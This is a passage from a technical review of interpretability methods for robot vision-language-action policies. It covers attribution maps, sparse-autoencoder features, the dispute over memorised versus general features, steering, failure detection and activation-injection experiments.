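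Correlated cues make such maps harder to interpret. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Its estimates in training would be the same either way, but the maps would differ.

### Whether varied training makes features readable

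When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 fixed levels, the learned features mostly responded to irrelevant background objects. The critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests it had memorised how long the level would take. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network's learned features will usually be interpretable at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not the basic graphics or rules, and the features they could interpret were indeed about objects.

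They tested this by varying the number of training levels. Two researchers judged how interpretable each agent's features were. The table shows their average ratings over two training runs.

| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 |
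| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 |

The ratings were subjective. The two researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it holds for robots, policies trained on narrow data would be both the most likely to have shortcuts and the hardest to interpret. An agent with readable features could still rely on a shortcut. For example, it could have clear features for coins and walls and still head for the wall if the training levels varied in everything except where the coin was.

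### Measuring influence on a robot's movement

*Embodied Interpretability* adapts masking to VLAs. It divides each camera image into the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and supports that the task needs (such as a cup and the table), and nuisance regions, which are everything else, including walls, reflections and unrelated objects. It then measures how much each region affects the policy's next movement.

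Formally, the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of a region is the divergence between the policy's probability distribution over actions with the region intact and the distribution with the region replaced by an average value. This is expensive to compute, so the researchers hide random combinations of regions behind a blur. If $a^*$ is the action for the full image, $\hat a_k$ the action under mask $k$, and $m_{i,k}$ is 1 when region $i$ stays visible and 0 when the mask hides it, then

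$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{i,k})\,\lVert\hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of masks and $p$ the probability that a region stays visible. The score is roughly the average squared change in the action over the masks that hide the region. Squared change can stand in for the divergence if the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around one best movement.

For example, suppose an image contains a cup, a gripper and a poster on the wall, each visible in half of the masks. In one policy, hiding the cup shifts the movement by 3 cm, hiding the gripper shifts it by another 1 cm in the same direction, and hiding the poster does nothing. Four equally likely masks hide the cup. The squared shift is 9 in the two where the gripper is visible and 16 in the two where it is hidden, so the cup's score is their average, 12.5. In the second policy in the table, the effects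 of the cup and the poster are swapped.

| Region | Policy guided by the cup | Policy guided by the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Gripper | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Poster (nuisance) | 6.5 | 12.5 |

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) summarises such a map in one number. Let $H_k$ be the highest-scoring regions that together make up $k$% of the total score. The ratio is the fraction of them that are nuisance regions, averaged over images:

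$$\text{NMR@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k\cap\text{nuisance}|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

At $k=10$, the top region is enough in both columns, so the ratio is 0 for the policy guided by the cup and 1 for the one guided by the poster.

The poster scores 6.5 even for the policy that ignores it, because masks that hide the poster often hide the cup or gripper too. The paper points out that the ranking is still correct. But its appendix also defines the ratio as the nuisance regions' share of the total score, which would be 24% for a policy that ignores the poster. Subtracting the average squared shift over all masks, which is 6.5 here, from each score would leave 6 for the cup, 2 for the gripper and 0 for the poster.

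### Whether the ratio predicts failure

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. The model succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the training tasks and 24.0% on the new tasks. Across all 41 tasks, each with five random seeds and 25 trials per seed, the correlation between NMR@10 and success was −0.77. Success rates tended to be lower on tasks where more of the influential regions were irrelevant.

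This is encouraging, but correctly predicting which policy will fail after a change would be stronger evidence. The correlation was calculated across familiar and new tasks together, so it may partly reflect the difference between those two groups. The researchers tried five values of $k$ and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Small objects could produce the same pattern without a shortcut, since they leave more background in the image and are harder to grasp. The policy never succeeded at three of the training tasks, including putting a ring on a peg, and a lack of precision could explain those failures. All the results come from one policy, so they do not show that the ratio can identify the more robust of two policies.

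A separate test altered the nuisance regions of 1,000 recordings by changing their texture, warping them or covering patches. Changes in the ISS map correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for maps of the vision encoder's attention. Some advantage is expected, because ISS itself measures changes in the action. ISS is also slow, taking 5.18 seconds to produce one map with 100 masks, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction. The simulator labels the nuisance regions exactly, but on a real robot another model would have to label them, and its mistakes would affect the ratio.

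*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applied ISS to four models that steer a robot through buildings. At 200 decision points, people marked the image regions that mattered for the next move. Between 48% and 66% of the top 1% of pixels in the ISS maps lay in those regions, compared with 42% to 52% for integrated gradients. The researchers suggest that the influence of the other regions might come from spurious correlations or limited training data. It might also come from useful context that people did not mark.

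The researchers found no apparent correlation between a model's sensitivity to its inputs and its success rate. For example, CorrectNav's planned movements changed substantially when they blurred its stored images of the route. When they blurred 90% of the stored images, CorrectNav's success rate fell from 56.0% to 35.8%, while that of AwareVLN, a less sensitive model, fell from 58.2% to 15.7%. ISS measures a change in the next action, which a model may be able to correct later.

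### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A map can look convincing even when it is nearly independent of what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed its maps. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the scores had changed. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

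Later work disputes how much this test proves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get excellent scores on it, because the noise before randomisation is unrelated to the noise after. They add that if the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, changing the upper layers cannot make that patch affect the output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Guided backpropagation and LRP also did better than plain gradients at finding the regions that most affected the output when blurred. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version.

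Passing or failing the test therefore does not prove that a map is accurate or that the method is useless. Better evidence comes from altering the highlighted content and checking whether the model makes the predicted error, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

### Masks that mislead the model

When part of an image is masked, a model may react to the mask as well as to the missing content. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed classifiers towards unrelated categories, which made the maps from LIME, a common masking method, indistinguishable from random ones. With vision transformers, researchers can drop the patches altogether, and this substantially reduced the bias. In medical scans, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking unimportant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy"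 even when the tumour remained visible.

ISS blurs parts of the image, which is milder than blacking them out. But with $p$ set to 0.3, the formula implies that about 70% of each test image is blurred, though elsewhere the paper describes $p$ as the share that is masked. A blur also leaves colours and the rough layout visible, so a policy that relied on a yellow tablecloth might hardly react to it. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided these problems by using real photographs, but real scenes that differ from a robot's training data in only one cue are harder to find.

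### Where the model looks and what it uses there

Even an accurate map shows only which part of the image a model relies on, not which property of that part. For a cat with an elephant's skin, the map would highlight the animal whether the network relied on its shape or its texture. *VLA-Trace* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with robots. When it replaced the target object in the camera images with background, average success fell by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT. Yet in the tests with moved objects, OpenVLA-OFT went to the target's old position. It may need the target in view to grasp it but use the rest of the scene to choose where to reach.

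The nuisance ratio would miss some of these shortcuts. It counts the target as relevant, so a policy that used the look of a bowl only as a signal to start a stored movement could have a ratio close to zero. So could a policy that reaches for the place it associates with an object's name, because the misleading cue is in the instruction, not the image.

Other cues are spread across the image. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering one region would not remove the cue. Camera angle and lighting also affect the whole picture. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) instead estimates how much each of several kinds of visual corruption contributes to a VLA's failure. The method needs only one observation and no clean copy of the image, but it works only for corruptions that researchers labelled in its training data.

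## Learned features in robot policies: general or memorised

An attribution map does not show which property of an image region a policy uses, so researchers also study learned features. These are directions in a network's activations that represent something, such as the gripper holding the bowl. In March 2026, one research group reported that nearly all the features it found in two VLAs were specific to particular training episodes or scenes. Another group later argued that the extraction method had produced this result.

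### Superposition and probes

Reading activations one coordinate at a time rarely works, because a single coordinate seldom corresponds to anything a person can name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so the directions for different quantities overlap. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and uses the direction (1, 0) for "bowl visible", (0, 1) for "gripper closed" and (0.6, 0.8) for "arm moving down". A large second coordinate could then mean that the gripper is closed or that the arm is moving down. The network can mostly distinguish these quantities as long as only a few are present at once.

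Researchers who know which quantity they want can train a probe to read it. A linear probe finds the weighted sum of coordinates that best predicts, say, whether the gripper holds the bowl. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained such probes on a version of π0.5 that put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot with a real robot arm. Probes on the backbone read facts about the robot and its next movement with a median AUROC of 0.998. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies.)

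Probes on a copy of π0.5 with untrained weights still reached 0.87 in the backbone, because the camera image and joint readings pass through it. In the untrained action expert, they did no better than chance. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that training put it there or that the policy uses it. Probes also need labels, so they can only test for cues that someone already suspects.

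### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code, a long list of strengths $\alpha_i$ of which nearly all are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the matching directions $u_i$ from a learned dictionary. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal L(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

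where $b$ is a constant vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous strengths. Take the three directions above, with $b=0$ and an activation of (1.2, 1.6). The code (0, 0, 2) rebuilds it exactly and costs $2\lambda$. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) also rebuilds it exactly but costs $2.8\lambda$, so training favours the explanation with a single learned feature, "arm moving down". Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few strengths.

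Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how to read a code with a toy example. A robot arm is coming down towards a bowl, and the SAE has six learned features:

| Learned feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper about to close | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm about to move down | 0.5 |

The gripper is about to close even though the feature for being near the bowl is off. The inactive feature suggests that the policy had not misjudged the distance to the bowl, which someone watching the robot could not tell from seeing the gripper close too early.

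The preference for short codes causes a problem when two things always occur together. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "soup" and (0, 1) for "reach for the left corner", and the soup has always stood in the left corner. Every activation that contains one then contains the other, for example as (1, 1). Two separate learned features incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, but one combined feature along the diagonal incurs only $1.41\lambda$, so the SAE will merge them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, an SAE can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Grant and colleagues object that in robot policies an object and its training location vary together in every learned feature, so steering one feature cannot show which of the two the policy follows. To separate them, an SAE would at least need activations from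 scenes where the object has moved.

A close reconstruction can also leave out information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the policy ran. At two layers of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured more than 99% of the variance, yet success on LIBERO fell from 68% to almost zero. Because OpenVLA selects each part of an action from a fixed set of values, a small error can change the selection, and the errors add up over a rollout. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tested.

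*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that concepts such as an ear or a face typically take up two to four dimensions of an image model's activations, with the eyes and nose in different regions of the face concept. An SAE gives each learned feature only one direction, so it may need several features to cover one such concept. Each of these features can look narrow, so a count of narrow features in a robot policy may include fragments of broad concepts.

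### Four statistics for every learned feature

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID. They recorded activations while the models processed demonstrations, using 1,693 episodes for LIBERO and a sample of 2,000 for DROID. Before training the SAEs, they averaged the vectors for all tokens (image patches and words) at each time step into one vector. Their backbone dictionaries had 2,048 learned features, as many as the layer has coordinates, because many features in larger ones never became active.

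Swann and colleagues checked samples of learned features by hand because a feature may not represent a single human concept. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable, meaning that each became active at a recognisable event or sight. This count includes features that respond to only one scene. They also trained an SAE on SigLIP, a pretrained image encoder that had never seen robot data. Its features were active far more densely and did not peak at events such as grasps. This suggests that the event features came from robot training, although the comparison shows only one episode.

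To sort thousands of features automatically, the researchers computed four statistics for each one:

- **Coverage:** the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- **Onsets:** how often it switches on during an episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- **Magnitude:** its highest strength in an episode, averaged over the same episodes.
- **Run length:** how long it stays on after each onset, as a share of the episode.

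One feature in the LIBERO model switches on when the gripper grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. It switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two, and it appears in more than 99% of episodes. Swann and colleagues call such features general. The features they call memorised respond to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task, and often stay on through most of an episode.

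The researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features from one layer by hand and left out ambiguous ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted statistics and converts the sum $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For LIBERO, the sum is

$$s=-4.20+1.89\,(\text{onsets})+1.80\,(\text{coverage})+0.52\,(\text{magnitude})-0.36\,(\text{run length})$$

The table applies this formula to three invented features.

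| Example | Onsets | Coverage | Magnitude | Run length | $s$ | Probability of being general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at every grasp and release | 2 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| On throughout a few episodes | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | −2.10 | 0.11 |
| On once in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.52 | 0.37 |

The formula classified all 30 labelled features correctly when the researchers left out each one in turn and predicted it from the others. But the third row shows a weakness in the formula. A feature that is active in every episode of every task still counts as memorised if it switches on only once per episode, unless its magnitude is close to 1 or higher. Swann and colleagues report magnitudes for two misclassified features, 0.04 and 0.07.

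One feature in the LIBERO model is active at the start of 73% of episodes whatever the task, probably because it represents the arm's home position. Another, in the DROID model, responds to grasping a lid, whether metal, glass, paper or plastic. It is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, but grasping lids is rare in DROID. Swann and colleagues give both as examples of general features that their formula misses, and conclude that the formula probably underestimates generality.

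### What the memorised shares measure

The formulas gave these results when applied to every active feature. The π0.5 figures combine four layers of its backbone, and the OpenVLA figures combine five layers.

| Policy and data | Learned features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal suite | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

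Swann and colleagues advise readers to compare the shares rather than take them at face value, and conclude that larger and more varied training data lead to more general features. Their DROID sample has 1,545 different tasks, compared with 40 in LIBERO. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the comparison uses two different formulas, because the researchers fitted a separate one for DROID with its own labelled features. For example, a feature with 1.5 onsets, a coverage of 0.5, a magnitude of 0.05 and a run length of 0.2 has a 0.37 probability of being general under the LIBERO formula and 0.58 under the DROID formula. It would therefore count as memorised in one model and general in the other. There is a reason to use different formulas, since appearing in half of DROID's varied episodes is stronger evidence that a feature is general than appearing in half of LIBERO's. However, some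 of the gap between 97% and 89% could come from the formulas.

The figure for OpenVLA is the least certain. Swann and colleagues used the LIBERO formula rather than fitting a separate one for this model. They also say in one place that the model was fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, and in another that it was matched to the Goal suite, which supplied the activations.

The share of features classed as memorised also depends heavily on the classifier and the layer. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) used the same four statistics and added three that measure how well a feature predicts later states and actions. It trained a new classifier on 222 labelled examples. For π0.5 on LIBERO, it classed as memorised 64.1% of the features for the current image and 44.4% of those for actions. Its activations came from the last layers or close to them, whereas Swann and colleagues sampled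 the whole depth of the backbone. A figure such as 97% memorised is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was produced.

### Steering a policy into hovering

Statistics can show when a feature is active but not what it does. Swann and colleagues therefore steered two general features in the LIBERO version of π0.5. From the tenth time step of each rollout onwards, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to every token in one backbone layer.

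The first feature was normally active when the gripper was above its target, just before a grasp. Strengthening it made the arm move to the object and hover over it without picking it up. This happened in three tasks, with a bowl, a moka pot and a can of alphabet soup. The other feature was normally active while the arm carried an object to its goal. Strengthening it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, again in three tasks. In the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

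These movements matched what the researchers expected from the features' activity and carried over between tasks, which is better evidence of a shared skill than coverage alone. But the researchers report no success counts for these tests and no comparison with random directions in the same tasks. They also found that steering many features with a clear meaning had little effect or an unpredictable one. Steering memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes apparently set off a stored movement.

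The experiment also doesn't show whether the second feature represents "go to the basket" or "go to the place where the basket usually is". In these scenes the basket stood roughly where it had stood in training, so the arm would make the same movement in both cases. A feature can thus be general across tasks and still be part of a shortcut based on position.

Jin and colleagues provide further evidence that tasks share features. They selected learned features whose activity changed at recurring events, such as grasps, and removed them one at a time. In OpenVLA, removing one of the top five features lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while removing randomly chosen features made no difference. Success fell about as much on other tasks in the suite as on the task used to select the feature, so many of these features seem to serve several tasks.

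In π0.5, removing a single backbone feature hardly changed the success rate, but removing one highly ranked feature from the action expert usually reduced it from 96.4% to almost zero. This drop shows that the policy depends on the feature, but not what the feature represents.

### Fine-tuning and knowledge insulation

Swann and colleagues also tracked the statistics as π0.5 was fine-tuned on DROID. Coverage fell and run length rose, as they would expect if features became narrower. The statistics moved in the opposite direction in a model trained with knowledge insulation, a method that stops the action expert's training from degrading the backbone's existing representations.

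The median probability that a feature was general changed little. It was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 90,000, and 0.206 with knowledge insulation. Swann and colleagues say that these results only weakly support using such statistics to monitor generality during training. They did not test whether the models with higher medians performed better in new scenes. Physical Intelligence had also used knowledge insulation for both versions of π0.5 in the table of memorised shares, so the method does not prevent a high share of memorised features.

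### The objection to averaging and hand naming

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the pessimistic result depends on how Swann and colleagues built their SAEs and named the features. They object to averaging all the tokens in a time step and to having a person name each feature after looking at the episodes where it is most active.

Averaging could hide general features. The backbone of π0.5 processes 768 image tokens and about 21 text tokens at each step. If a feature is active at only one word, averaging reduces its strength by a factor of almost 800, and the SAE may drop it. The overall look of the scene affects many image tokens, so averaging preserves it. It also changes little during an episode, so a feature that tracks it will have few onsets and a long run length, and the formula classifies features with that profile as memorised.

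Grant and colleagues found that averaging action tokens can remove information that matters for movement. When they averaged the 50 action tokens of π0.5 and put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance. The averaged code is therefore incomplete, but this result doesn't show that the missing features are general.

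Swann and colleagues had tried a partial alternative, keeping the text tokens separate but still averaging the patches of each camera image. They found the resulting features less interpretable, with fewer than ten per layer showing signs of generality. One of these SAEs contained a feature that linked the word "pot" to images of pots and lids, but only in episodes with that kind of task. Because the test still averaged the image patches, it doesn't settle the dispute.

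The objection to hand naming does less to explain the 97% figure, because the classifier produced it and people labelled only the 30 features used to fit that classifier. Swann and colleagues also required a pattern to recur in held-out episodes before they labelled a feature general. Names chosen by eye could be wrong, but nothing suggests that the errors would mostly make features look memorised.

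### Names that have to hold on new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues' own method, MIND, trains an SAE on nearly every token separately, with four times as many learned features as the layer has coordinates. Before looking at any feature, the researchers fix a list of concepts. Some describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "gripper about to close". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true of it.

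The researchers name a feature after a concept if the concept is true for at least 90% of the feature's activations (precision), the feature is active for at least 5% of the concept's occurrences (recall), and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, they choose the one with the highest recall. They then repeat the tests on episodes not used to train the SAE or choose the name. There, the feature must be active in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its activations coming from any one of them.

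Suppose the gripper is about to close at 1,000 points in the data. A feature that is active 60 times, 57 of them at those points, has a precision of 95% and a recall of 5.7%, so it gets the name. Names given by this rule are therefore reliable when the feature is active, but the feature can be quite narrow.

For OpenVLA, the researchers used nine tasks from each suite for fitting, then tested the feature names on new starting positions and on a tenth task. Some names for SAE features passed, covering both states and actions. No names passed for single coordinates, random directions, neurons or the features of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA. This is good evidence that some learned features keep their meaning beyond the episodes used to name them. However, the new episodes came from the same suites, and LIBERO's starting positions vary by only a few centimetres.

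In a harder test on π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to about 12 cm and rotated them by up to 45 degrees in one task from each suite. The policy still succeeded in 70% of its first 400 attempts. On held-out layouts, the policy's SAEs still had named features for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single coordinates.

Some features tracked an object in the image. When the basket feature was active at an image patch, the patch showed the basket 92% of the time, while a prediction from the patch's position alone was right only 9% of the time. So π0.5 represents where the basket is now, not just where it usually appears. The researchers did not steer this feature, so it is unclear how much the arm's destination depends on it.

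Ahmed and colleagues never calculate what share of all features are general, so these results don't show that most are. In each OpenVLA suite, between 28 and 59 of the 16,384 features kept a name at new starting positions. That is at most 0.4%, about the same as the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues classed as general in OpenVLA. For π0.5, the failure detector used 4,425 named features, at most 12% of those in its dictionaries. The remaining features are not necessarily memorised, since many could represent something not on the list of concepts. The two groups also used different layers, dictionary sizes and criteria. A direct test would train both kinds of SAE on the same layer and episodes, then apply one definition of generality to both.

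### When the name and the effect disagree

Ahmed and colleagues also fixed named features at 1.5 times their highest normal strength while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm as the name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For these 12, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Fixing other features or random activation directions at a matching strength never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. For the other two concepts, both downward movements, the share rose less, to 54% and 68%.

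In π0.5, the named features moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. The table gives the share of steps in the positive direction along one axis.

| Change to π0.5 | Steps in the positive direction | Same change with random features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | |
| Fix the feature named for positive movement | 6% | 48% |
| Fix a feature weakly linked to negative movement | 100% | 22% |

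The last of these interventions also reduced task success from 100% to zero. Supervised probes had the same problem, as the directions that best predicted a movement pointed slightly away from those that would cause it. The researchers conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its actions rather than from a mistake in naming. This matters for the study of shortcuts because a feature that reliably accompanies a cue or a movement can have the opposite effect on the policy from the one its name suggests.

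### Detecting failures while the robot moves

MIND uses the named features to raise an alarm when a rollout is going wrong. At each step, it records whether each feature is active, how active it has been recently and how often it has switched on or off. A classifier trained on successful and failed episodes turns these records into a score. On π0.5 in simulation, the score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a similar detector that used the full activations, a difference well within the margin of error. At the chosen alarm threshold, MIND caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, and the other detector caught 95% with false alarms in 6%.

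MIND's advantage is that its score splits into contributions from named concepts. For instance, they may show that the gripper was about to close although no feature for a grasp had become active. A language model turns this record into a short explanation, but the explanations identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA and about a third of cases with π0.5.

Detection was also weak on the real robot. The AUROC was 0.70 for putting the pot and lid on the stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and the margins of error for both include chance. The detector based on full activations did about as well, at 0.74 and 0.61. The best of the other versions specified in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to the operator stopping the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, which kept the recordings short. When they cut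 the simulated OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts but kept each failure at full length, the AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. This supports their explanation, although the real setting differed in other ways too.

MIND's main limitation for detecting shortcuts is its list of concepts. The list covers the gripper, the phase of the task, contact with objects and the direction of movement, but not camera angle, background or an object's former position. If a policy moved the arm to where the basket used to be, MIND might report that the soup was never placed in the basket, but it has no concept for the cue that sent the arm there. Researchers could add concepts for such cues, but they would first have to suspect that the policy relies on them.

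### Whether a narrow feature is evidence of a shortcut

Swann and colleagues use "memorised" to cover more than stored answers or movements. A feature that is active only in one kitchen may represent that kitchen. Recognising a scene becomes part of a shortcut only if the policy uses the scene to choose its movement when it should be using the instruction or the object's current position. To establish that, researchers have to change the feature or the scene and observe how the arm moves.

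Narrow features can also come from the SAE itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of concepts, so the features it finds partly reflect the method's assumptions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that ordinary SAEs break a continuous variable into fragments. If a policy represents the gripper's height as one continuous variable, an SAE could therefore split it into dozens of features, each active only at certain heights. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats an SAE's directions only as candidates for the features that a model uses.

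A shortcut can also depend on broad features. In the experiments by Xing and colleagues, half of the demonstrations came from one range of viewpoints, and the policy used the viewpoint to choose its task. A feature for that viewpoint would be active throughout half of the episodes. The LIBERO formula would give it a probability of about 0.15 and label it memorised, but it would do the same if the policy used the viewpoint properly, to work out where objects are. The features for grasping and carrying would count as general even if the policy always moved the arm to the wrong place.

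If the memorised share measures reliance on shortcuts, success rates should fall more for policies with a higher share when objects move or instructions change. Nobody has tested this across a range of policies. Mai and colleagues classed 64.1% of π0.5's features for the current image as memorised and 99.4% of those in X-VLA, another VLA, yet the two policies succeeded in 96.6% and 95.8% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts. Policies can pass those tasks with or without shortcuts, so a better test would compare policies on versions with moved objects or changed instructions.

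## Overwriting a policy's internal activations

A policy's activations can contain information that the policy does not use. Grant and colleagues looked for the coordinates in the last layer of π0.5's action expert that best distinguish four LIBERO tasks. A classifier based on this layer identified the task 71.9% of the time. While the arm performed one task, the researchers replaced the values of the 20 most informative of the layer's 1,024 coordinates with values from another task. In three of five pairs of tasks, the arm still completed its original task every time. But replacing 15 coordinates linked to the direction of movement had just as little effect, so changing so few coordinates may be too weak a test of whether the policy uses the information in them.

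A stronger test is activation injection, which replaces a policy's activations in one rollout with those recorded in another. Grant and colleagues used it to find out whether policies have a concept of a task or replay stored movements.

### Replaying one task during another

The researchers record a policy's activations while it completes task A. They then put the policy in scene B, give it the instruction for task B, and overwrite its activations at every time step with those from task A. They reason that a policy with a concept of task A would adapt that task to scene B, while one that replays coordinates would follow the path it took in task A. In π0.5, they overwrite the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action positions and leave the image and instruction tokens unchanged.

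To measure which task the arm followed, they compared its action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary rollouts of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B)$$

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the action has a cosine of 0.9 with task A and 0.2 with task B, $\Delta_t$ is 0.7 and the arm is following A. Grant and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties, so cosines of 0.50 and 0.47 would count as one. Their main override rate leaves out ties and is the share of the remaining comparisons that favour A. The table also gives the rates with ties included. All figures except the number of episodes are percentages.

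| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override without ties | Override with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 39.5 or 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

Ties matter most for X-VLA, where they make up 60% of steps. The 99.8% figure excludes them, and 99.8% of the remaining 40% is 39.9%, almost exactly the lower rate in the table. So hardly any of the ties leaned towards A. A tie can occur because both tasks call for the same movement at that moment, which is harmless, or because the arm's movement resembles neither task, in which case the injection has only disrupted the policy. We can't tell from X-VLA's failure at task B which kind was more common, because setting any one of its layers to zero also reduced its success to zero.

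The higher figure for X-VLA and the 6.7% for GR00T come from a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity. Only 5.6% of GR00T's comparisons on that measure were ties, so ties cannot account for the drop from 57.0%. Whether GR00T followed the injected task therefore depends on the measure used.

SmolVLA's 52.1% override rate is the average of two experiments. Injecting activations into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting them into its vision-language backbone gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its backbone and expert layers alternate. But they overwrote only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on, whereas they replaced the whole output in π0.5, so the difference in method may partly explain the weaker effect.

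To check that the content of the injected activations mattered, the researchers replaced them in π0.5 with random vectors of the same length. The arm's movement was closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. Success at task B fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO's Goal suite and from 92% to zero on Object. Random vectors thus disrupt the policy without sending the arm along task A's path.

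The override rate can be high even if the arm does not reproduce that path exactly. Injecting the recorded steps in shuffled order still gave a rate of 70% to 87%. A shuffled recording cannot reproduce a movement step by step, so the rate must largely reflect the general direction of movement. On a stricter test that compares whole paths, π0.5's path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of episodes on Goal and 86.4% on Spatial, but in only 45.8% of 24 episodes on Long, where injection often cut the rollout short.

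### A recorded movement on a real arm

Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a real robot arm. Without intervention, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then injected activations from stacking blocks while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and vice versa. The table gives the number of trials in which the arm performed the injected task.

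| Replacement activations | Told to move the toy, injected with block stacking | Told to stack blocks, injected with the toy task |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

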